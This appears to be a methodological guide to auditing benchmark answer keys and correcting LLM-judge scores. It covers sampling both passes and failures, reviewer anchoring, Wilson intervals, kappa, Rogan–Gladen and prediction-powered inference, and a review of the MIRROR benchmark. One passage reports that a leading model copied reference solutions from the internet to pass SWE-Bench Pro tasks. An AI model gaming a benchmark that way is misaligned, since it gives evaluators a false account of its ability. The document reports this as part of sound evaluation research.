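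In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how much more common wrong labels are among images that classifiers get wrong. ImageNet is a collection of photographs with labels such as animal species, and people have relabelled its 50,000 validation images. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. Someone who audited only those images and applied the result to the whole set would overestimate the error rate more than fivefold.

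### Why the sample needs items that models got right

A sample should also include items on which every model agrees with the key, because an error shared by the models and the key looks the same as a correct answer. The 60 control questions in the medical audit served this purpose, although another model checked them.

A one-sided audit covers only items on which the tested model was marked wrong. It finds the faults that lowered the model's score, but it misses faulty items on which the model was marked right.

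Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, of which 20 are faulty. Models A and B each solve 56 of the 80 sound items, so both have a true accuracy of 70%. Each is also marked right on 10 of the faulty items. An auditor reviews only A's failures and removes the 10 faulty items among them. B had been marked right on 5 of the removed items.

| Items scored | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 66/100 = 66% | 66/100 = 66% |
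| Without the 10 faulty items that A failed | 66/90 = 73.3% | 61/90 = 67.8% |
| Without all 20 faulty items | 56/80 = 70% | 56/80 = 70% |

The audit makes A look 5.5 points better than B, although they are equally good. Every item the auditor removed was faulty, so rechecking the removals would not reveal the problem. The same caution applies to the four physics benchmarks on which Ansari and colleagues reviewed only rejected answers.

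Guo measured this effect on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model could not classify. When Guo added the correct labels to the accepted answers without removing the wrong ones, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When only the correct labels counted, its score on a slightly smaller set rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance. The model gained points on 26% of the images it had originally got wrong, but lost points on 13% of those it had got right, because it had been credited for naming objects that were not in the picture.

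Lucky passes are common in programming benchmarks too, because tests cover only part of what a program should do. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for strengthening the tests of SWE-bench Verified by adding tests for code that the original ones never ran and tests that reject plausible but wrong solutions. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 solutions that had previously passed. Some of these rejections may be wrong. Before this count, the method's developers had revised or removed new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to details of the reference solution. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports that all 30 systems in the comparison changed rank.

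An auditor who reads only failed attempts will also miss passes that come from cheating. While revising SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the reference solution from the internet on 351 of the tasks it passed. With access blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks.

Auditors should sample both passes and failures, without telling reviewers which are which. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a statistics paper about AI-written labels, recommends the same design for research data. In its example, correcting the labels' false negatives removed all the bias in the result, while correcting their false positives removed none.

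### Who should review, and how many people?

Reviewers need enough expertise to work out the answer themselves. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors when recognizing them required understanding what counts as a valid figure, although the rules for this were at the bottom of every screen. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

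Answer keys in law or medicine often contain errors of this harder kind, which even careful people are likely to miss without training in the subject. For the same reason, the engineers who revised SWE-Bench Pro each worked in a programming language they use professionally. Reviewers must also do the work themselves, and developers can't assume they will, given the doubts about Belebele's human translation.

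Auditors can test reviewers by mixing in items whose labels are already known to be right or wrong. Guo's single annotator received 14 images with labels known to be wrong and missed 4 of them, but did not reject any correct labels. An error rate based on this annotator's work is therefore probably too low, and Guo reports a corrected figure alongside the original. For ImageNet-Hard's images from other sources, the correction raised the share of wrong labels from 41% to 57%. The corrected figure is very uncertain because the correction is based on only 14 test images.

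The value of additional reviewers depends on how their verdicts are combined. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of the faulty items and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Rule for flagging an item | Faulty items caught | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 27% |
| Majority of three | 65% | 3% |
| Majority of five | 68% | 1% |

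OpenAI used the "any one of three" rule in 2024. This is sensible for building a clean benchmark, because losing some sound tasks does little harm when there are plenty. But it makes the 68.3% of tasks removed a poor estimate of how many were faulty, and OpenAI thought the filtering was probably overzealous. A majority vote avoids most false alarms but misses about a third of the faults, even with five reviewers. In practice, reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle faults, so the gain from adding people will be smaller than in the table.

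### Does seeing the model's answer sway people?

In psychology, anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The clearest evidence of it in labelling comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), an experiment in which 410 online workers assigned themes to quotations from community discussions on topics such as vaccination. Five people labelled each quotation. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4, while others saw no suggestions.

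Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels on average. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this increase. The suggestions didn't make workers faster, but most groups felt more confident with them.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels as the answer key for GPT-4. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels workers made without its suggestions and 0.79 against those they made after seeing them. The score was higher because the suggestions had moved the workers' labels closer to GPT-4's, not because the model had improved.

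Agreement between reviewers also becomes less informative when they have all seen the same suggestion. All five workers agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone, and with 38% when the interface had already highlighted the labels.

These themes are partly a matter of interpretation, so some workers may have accepted a reasonable label that they had not thought of. This is less likely when a question has only one correct answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The difference is about four of the 152 judgements in each condition, so it could easily be chance. But the justifications didn't make these students much better at spotting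 mistakes, which is what people usually hope for when they ask a model to explain its answer.

A model's findings can also make reviewers stricter. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) report that one reviewer of AI-generated video advertisements marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the model's findings on screen. Two weeks later, the same reviewer checked the same advertisements without the findings and marked 19%. Nobody had established which scenes were faulty, so either figure could be closer to the truth. On a separate set of scenes that people had labelled blind, slightly less than half of the model's flags were correct, which suggests that some of the reviewer's extra marks were false alarms.

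Models sway some people more easily than others. In the emissions study, participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, because they let fewer errors through. The half of the participants who had to type in a correction whenever they rejected an AI figure also rejected fewer figures than the other half. A review form should therefore require the same amount of work for "correct" and "incorrect", such as a short reason in either case.

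### Holding back the reference material

Reviewers sometimes need material that would bias them if they saw it too early, so *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) split its review into two stages. KLEAR is a set of Korean multiple-choice questions meant to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to apply it. A language model writes each question from a fixed list of facts and rules, so that a harder question requires the same knowledge as the easier one it is based on.

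In the first stage, annotators assess the question's quality without seeing the list. Someone who has already read the list knows what the question is meant to ask and may not notice unclear wording. In the second stage, the annotators receive the list and judge whether it contains all the knowledge needed to answer the question and whether the question requires the intended kind of reasoning.

The annotators reviewed 301 questions that had passed eleven automatic criteria and found at least one defect in 49 (16%). The most common defect was poor readability. The 16% could be too low because the annotators were professional data workers, and some of the source questions came from licensing exams in law and medicine, so they could have missed errors that only a specialist would see. The annotators also had to give a reason only when they found a problem, which may have discouraged them from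 reporting some problems.

Scale AI's engineers checked their repairs to SWE-Bench Pro by having a second engineer write a complete solution from the revised instructions. This engineer had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They accepted the repair only if the new solution passed the hidden tests. If the instructions omit something the tests require, the second engineer will probably fail, whereas someone who only reads the task may not notice the gap. This takes much longer than reading, so it makes most sense for repaired items and a small random sample.

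### Settling disputes

When reviewers disagree, a third person should look at the evidence rather than count votes. In the SWE-Bench Pro revision, engineers recorded whether each claim held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the line of the file that supported their decision. The most important flags received a second independent review and then a third from the project team. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks, most often because a supposed leak of the solution in the instructions was not a real problem.

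Some items remain unclear even to experts, and forcing a decision hides this. Guo's annotator examined 200 images from ImageNet-A, another set of difficult photographs, and marked 60 as unclear. Of the other 140, 14 (10%) had a wrong label. The error rate across all 200 is 7% if all the unclear images are counted as correctly labelled, and 37% if they are all counted as wrong. An audit should report this range and how often the reviewers agreed before anyone settled their disputes.

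### Using a model without losing independence

Keeping models out of the review altogether would also be a mistake, because people miss many faults that a model can find. The 2024 screening of SWE-bench Verified left at least 82 faulty tasks in the benchmark, even though three trained developers had read each one. OpenAI argues that such flaws are now easier to find because models can inspect instructions, tests and failed attempts in far more depth than was practical before.

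Models also don't get tired. In the study of video advertisements, the reviewer who worked without the model's findings marked 25% of the scenes in the first 20 advertisements but 12% in the last 20, and the time spent on each fell from 4.4 to 1.5 minutes. With the findings on screen, the same reviewer marked at least half of the scenes throughout. Even in labelling tasks that people do well, a model's output can include something they missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators made a first judgement before seeing the model's output. They missed that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" was a sign of a vegetarian speaker, which the model's output included.

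*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses the same principle for grading. Reviewers first write their own list of criteria, then see the response and grade it, and only afterwards see the automatic criteria and scores. Adapted to a benchmark's answer keys, the order of work could be:

1. Draw a random sample from the whole benchmark, without regard to how any model answered. Draw a second sample from the items that a model flagged, and add some items whose status is already known.
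2. Mix the items so that reviewers can't tell where each one came from.
3. Have at least two qualified people answer each question separately, without the key or any model output, and record their answers.
4. Show them the key and any source material, and have them record whether the item is sound.
5. Show them the model's verdict and reasoning. They may change their judgement, but the earlier one stays on record, along with the reason for the change.
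6. Have another expert settle the remaining disagreements, with "unclear" as a possible result.

The reviewers' step 4 judgements on the random sample can be used to estimate the error rate without the model's influence. Their changes in step 5 show how many faults the model helped them find, and an expert can check whether they had good reasons for those changes or simply deferred to the model. Reviewers can find more faults to repair in the targeted sample, but its results are left out of the estimate.

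Repaired items should go through the review again. In KLEAR, a model revised the 49 defective questions using the annotators' comments, and 14 of them failed the second review. Eight of those 14 had a defect that the revision introduced.

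## How large must the sample be, and what does it prove?

Suppose reviewers check 100 randomly chosen items and find nothing wrong. If 3% of the benchmark's items were faulty, the chance of drawing 100 sound ones would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. If 5% were faulty, the chance would be 0.6%. A clean sample of 100 therefore makes an error rate of 5% very unlikely, but it can't rule out 3%.

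If reviewers check *n* random items and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that fewer than 1% of the items are faulty, reviewers have to check about 300 and find no faults. One fault among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

### When the sample contains faults

Most samples contain some faults, and reviewers then need a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true error rate in about 95 of 100 samples. The textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly when faults are rare. If the sample contains none, it gives an interval from 0 to 0. The Wilson interval doesn't have this problem. With *p* as the share of faulty items in the sample and *z* = 1.96, it is

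(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 4 faults in 100 items, this gives 5.7% ± 4.1 percentage points, or 1.6% to 9.8%. The table shows how the range narrows as the sample grows.

| Items checked | Highest error rate if no item is faulty | Wilson interval if 4% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 1.1–13.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 1.6–9.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.0–7.7% |
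| 500 | 0.6% | 2.6–6.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0–5.4% |

Reviewers need about four times as many items to make the interval half as wide. The size of the benchmark hardly matters unless they read a large part of it, so 200 random items are about as informative for a benchmark of 100,000 items as for one of 10,000.

The right sample size depends on the decision. A small sample can be enough to reject a benchmark. The Icelandic auditors read only 28 items of the translated MMLU, but even if two of those were valid, the confidence interval for the share of valid items would reach only 23%, so the translation is unusable. Showing that a benchmark can separate two models one point apart takes far more items. Wrong keys are unlikely to reverse such a gap if they affect at most 1% of items, and confirming a rate that low takes a sample of 300 items with no wrong keys.

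The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the reviewers recognize every fault they see. If they catch only 60% of faults, the upper limit on the error rate for a clean sample of 100 rises from 3% to about 5%. By the rule of three, the 60 unflagged control questions in the medical audit give an upper limit of 5%, but only if Claude Opus 5.5 would have noticed every wrong key.

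### Estimating how many faults a screener missed

A screener's recall depends on how many faulty items it passed, so reviewers have to read some of the passed items too. Medical researchers have the same difficulty because, as Walter points out in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test result. Even a modest sample would help in benchmark audits. If OpenAI's engineers had read a random 60 of the 445 tasks that the filter passed on SWE-Bench Pro and found none broken, they could have concluded that the filter probably missed no more than about 22 broken tasks.

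Suppose a model screens 10,000 items and flags 1,000. Reviewers then check 200 random items from each group:

| | Items | Checked | Faulty in the sample | Estimated faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 800 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | | 980 |

The benchmark has about 980 faulty items, or 9.8%. The screener's precision is 80%, and its recall is about 82% (800 of 980). Pooling the two samples would give 164 faults in 400 items, or 41%, which is too high because half of the sampled items come from the tenth of the benchmark that the screener flagged. The Pali figures have the same limitation, because Metzger deliberately oversampled difficult translations.

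The recall estimate is imprecise because it depends on only four faults found in the unflagged sample, each of which represents 45 in the benchmark. If the flagged items contain 800 faults, finding five in the sample instead of four would lower estimated recall from 82% to 78%. The 95% Wilson interval for 4 in 200 runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, or between 70 and 453 missed faults among the 9,000 unflagged items, so recall could be between 64% and 92%.

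The flagged sample adds little to this uncertainty. Its interval is 739 to 850 faults among the flagged items, which would change recall only from 80% to 83%. Extra reading time is therefore better spent on unflagged items. If a sample of 800 unflagged items had 16 faults, the same 2% rate, the range for recall would narrow to between 73% and 88%.

Sampling the two groups separately still makes good use of the reviewers' time. In this example, it estimates the total number of faults to within about 180. A simple random sample of 400 items from the whole benchmark would include only about 40 flagged items and would estimate the total to within about 290.

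### What agreement between reviewers measures

Audits often report how well two reviewers agreed. Suppose they check the same 100 items:

| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A accepts | 94 | 2 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 3 | 1 |

They agree on 95 items. But A accepts 96% of the items and B accepts 97%, so they would often agree even if they judged at random at those rates. Both would accept 0.96 × 0.97 = 93.12% of the items by chance and reject 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.12%, which makes 93.24% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers exceed this chance level, as a share of the possible improvement:

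kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa here is (0.95 − 0.9324)/(1 − 0.9324), or about 0.26. It is low because the reviewers agreed on only one of the six items that at least one of them rejected.

Kappa depends heavily on how common faults are. If the reviewers had both accepted 48 items, both rejected 47 and differed on the same five, agreement would again be 95%, but kappa would be 0.90. Kappa is also unstable when faults are rare. In the original table, if both reviewers had rejected one of the 94 items they both accepted, kappa would have risen from 0.26 to 0.42. An audit should therefore publish the table's four counts along with kappa.

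Percent agreement and kappa measure only how closely the two reviewers agree, so they don't detect errors that both reviewers miss. If ten of the 94 accepted items have wrong answer keys that both reviewers overlooked, agreement is still 95% and kappa is still 0.26. Two reviewers who learned the same outdated rule can make the same mistakes and still have a kappa of 1.

### Correcting a model judge's score

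A human-checked sample can also be used to correct a model judge's score, because it shows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. The method comes from epidemiology, where imperfect tests lead to wrong counts of people with a disease. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive results is a poor estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a way to correct it.

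In grading, sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The observed score consists of the correct answers it accepts and the wrong ones it lets through:

observed score = true score × sensitivity + (1 − true score) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true score gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

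Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 marks 80% of a model's answers correct. The corrected score is (0.80 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.70/0.85, or 82.4%. With this judge, the uncorrected score is too low for models whose true accuracy is above 66.7%, because wrong rejections outnumber wrong acceptances, and too high for models below that level.

The formula fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. Such a judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information. The formula can also give impossible results. With the judge from the earlier example, an observed score of 97% would become 102%. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, warns that such a result is inconsistent with the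 assumed sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator should then measure both again.

#### The price of the correction

Evaluators have to estimate the two error rates from a limited number of human-checked responses, which makes the corrected score less certain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes this into account. Apart from small adjustments, its standard error is

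√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *θ*²·*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)²·*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

- *p* is the observed score on *n* responses, and *θ* is the corrected score.
- *q*₁ is the sensitivity, measured on *m*₁ correct responses.
- *q*₀ is the specificity, measured on *m*₀ wrong responses.

If the judge grades 2,000 responses and is tested on 100 correct and 100 wrong ones, the corrected score is 82.4% ± 4.8 points. Without the correction, the evaluator would report 80% ± 1.8 points, a much narrower interval that doesn't contain 82.4%. In a simulation with a weaker judge, Lee and colleagues found that uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true score, while corrected ones did about 95% of the time.

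Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the sensitivity, because most of the answers are correct. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot sample to find out which error rate matters more. Their rule would divide the 200 checks into about 148 correct and 52 wrong responses, which reduces the margin to 4.3 points. In practice this division can only be approximate, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which responses are correct.

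On real data the intervals can be wide. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The correction removed most of the bias in the win rates of six models, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

### Prediction-powered inference

A simpler correction doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. In prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, people check a random sample of the responses that the judge has graded. The evaluator then adds the average difference between the human and the model verdicts to the judge's average:

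corrected score = judge's average on the other responses + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) in the sample

Each verdict counts as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Suppose the judge grades 2,000 responses and a person checks 200 of them. In this sample, the judge wrongly rejected 8 correct answers and wrongly accepted 3 incorrect ones, so the person's average verdict is (8 − 3)/200, or 2.5 percentage points, higher than the judge's. If the judge accepted 80% of the other 1,800 responses, adding this difference gives a corrected score of 82.5%.

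The person marked 161 of the 200 responses correct. These verdicts alone give a score of 80.5% ± 5.5 points, whereas the combined estimate is 82.5% ± 3.7 points. Without the judge, a person would have to check at least 400 responses to get an interval that narrow.

#### Which assumptions are safer?

Both methods assume that the human verdicts are right. Prediction-powered inference also needs the average difference between the judge's verdicts and the human ones to be the same in the sample as in the rest of the data. A random sample from the same responses ensures this, apart from chance, whatever kinds of mistakes the judge makes. The Rogan–Gladen formula requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the sample as in the rest of the data, but the share of correct answers may differ.

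This matters when evaluators reuse an old sample. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 gives an average that is 3.5 points too low on an easy set, where 90% of the answers are correct, and 2.5 points too high on a hard set, where 50% are correct. An evaluator who applied the easy set's correction to the hard set would add 3.5 points instead of subtracting 2.5, so the final score would be 6 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give the correct 50%.

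But a judge's error rates can also change from one tested model to the next, as Fiedler (2026) found on MMLU-Pro in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler compared how well answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B were judged, using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one.

| Subject | Judge | On Gemma's answers | On Qwen's answers |
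|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Mistral Large isn't related to Gemma, so similarity between the judge and the tested model can't be the whole explanation.

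Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can reverse their order. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and model B 76%. The judge accepts 95% of the correct answers from both, but it also accepts 10% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, so it scores A at 78.0% and B at 81.8%. If the evaluator corrects both scores with the error rates measured on A, A gets the right score of 80% but B gets 84.5%, and B's false lead grows from 3.8 to 4.5 points. Fiedler found such a reversal in the biology data, and the confidence interval did not reveal it.

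For most benchmark audits, prediction-powered inference with a fresh random sample for each tested model is the safer choice. It takes more human work, because ten models with 200 checks each need 2,000 checks. An evaluator who wants to share one sample across models should first measure how well the judge performs on each model, which offsets some of the work saved by sharing.

### How much human work can a judge save?

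The more closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones, the smaller the human sample can be. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the two sets of verdicts have a correlation of *ρ*, no unbiased method of combining them can multiply the effective size of the human sample by more than 1/(1 − *ρ*²). With a correlation of 0.7, this factor is 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 2. Collecting more model verdicts doesn't raise the limit.

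They then considered a judge whose verdicts are right no more often than the tested model's answers. In that case *ρ*² is at most 0.5, so the judge can replace at most half of the human checks. An evaluator who would otherwise need 1,000 human verdicts still needs at least 500. Evaluators of the newest and strongest models are usually in this situation, because the available judges are often no better than the models they assess.

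The savings were usually smaller in practice. On MMLU and on a set of chatbot comparisons, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama2-7b. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models people use.

A judge can save more when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4. Such accuracy is often realistic when the judge has a reliable answer key, but the limit of 2 is more relevant when the judge writes the key or grades without one.

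Dorner and colleagues also show why a high rate of agreement with people proves little. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of a model's responses, its score for that model could still be up to 5 points too high or too low, so two models almost 10 points apart could be ranked in the wrong order. Even a judge with no bias can be useless. If a model is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its answers at random, the judge's average is correct and it agrees with people on 82% of the answers, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right.

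#### When people alone do better

Correcting a judge's grades with the Rogan–Gladen formula can give a worse estimate of a model's score than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues compared two ways to use the same number of human checks: measuring the judge's error rates and estimating the tested model's score directly. They assumed that the judge could grade an unlimited number of responses for free.

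If the judge is equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers, it must be right more than about 85% of the time to be worth using. A judge that is right 90% of the time gives a more precise result only for models whose true score is between 17% and 83%. At 95%, the range is 6% to 94%. A very strong model makes few mistakes, so a sample graded by humans already measures its score precisely, and the judge's errors add more uncertainty than its extra verdicts remove.

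Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on the chatbot comparisons, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. Current judges may do better, but evaluators have to check this for their own task.

Newer versions of prediction-powered inference avoid this loss by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they correlate weakly with the human ones. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human sample alone.

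### A real audit: MIRROR

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models know their own limits and act accordingly. Language models wrote its 5,000 basic questions, and a question stayed if at least two of three other model checks gave the same answer. To test the automatic labels, one author checked 420 items with the automatic scores hidden, then reviewed the disagreements in a separate pass.

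The audit covered six of the benchmark's experiments. The intervals in the last column are Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts:

| Part of the benchmark | Items checked | Disagreements | Counted as labelling errors | Interval for labelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic questions | 50 | 7 | 1 | 0.4–10.5% |
| Tasks that combine two subjects | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0–7% |
| Reaction to feedback | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0–13% |
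| Misleading framing | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0–13% |
| Spotting false premises | 220 (all) | 35 | 0 | – |
| Acting alone or asking for help | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0–7% |
| Total | 420 | 43 | 1 | |

Wang mentions 42 disagreements in the text, but the agreement rates for the separate parts imply 43. Wang attributes 40 to a program that misread the model's response, one to an ambiguous item and one to a labelling error. Wang gives no cause for the remaining disagreement, which was about the basic questions.

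Wang reports a genuine error rate of 0.24%, or 1 in 420. This figure is misleading for the same reason as the pooled 41% in the screening example. The 220 items about false premises make up more than half of the audited sample, while only 50 items represent the much larger set of basic questions. The single error was among those 50, so the error rate for basic questions is 2%, with an interval up to 10.5%. The error-free samples of 25 and 50 items are also too small to show that errors are rare.

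The 0.24% also leaves out the 40 misread responses, which are grader errors that affect the scores too. In the part about false premises, the program's label differed from the author's on 35 of 220 items, or 16%. Wang concludes that the extreme scores in this part, where some models caught every false premise and one caught none, reflect the models' real behaviour. The audit only weakly supports this conclusion, because the published counts don't show which models gave the misread responses.

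Because the author labelled the items without seeing the automatic labels, the 10% disagreement rate is a fair measure of how often one person and the automatic labels differ. The finding that only one disagreement was a genuine error is weaker evidence, because the same author decided the cause of each disagreement after seeing the automatic label and had an interest in the benchmark being sound.

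#### What five raters add

Wang later had five people label a set of 600 items blind. All five gave the same label to 513 items (85.5%). Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 89.7% to 96.3%, and kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. A version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.85.

These results answer the objection that the first audit depended on a single person's reading, because they show that different people can apply the labels in much the same way. But Wang reports only how well the raters agreed with one another, not how often their majority matched the automatic label, so the check can't narrow the intervals in the table. The five raters also were not unanimous on 87 items. With that much disagreement, an audit would need a clear rule for settling disputes before it could measure an error rate as low as 0.24%.

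According to the benchmark's documentation, model-generated questions may have wrong answer keys, and users should verify a sample before any high-stakes evaluation. The project's main finding draws on 597 tasks about acting alone or asking for help, but the project hadn't finished checking their answers. A separate model examined how 297 of these tasks divide into two parts and flagged 54 (18%) for manual review. Wang doesn't report any results from that review.
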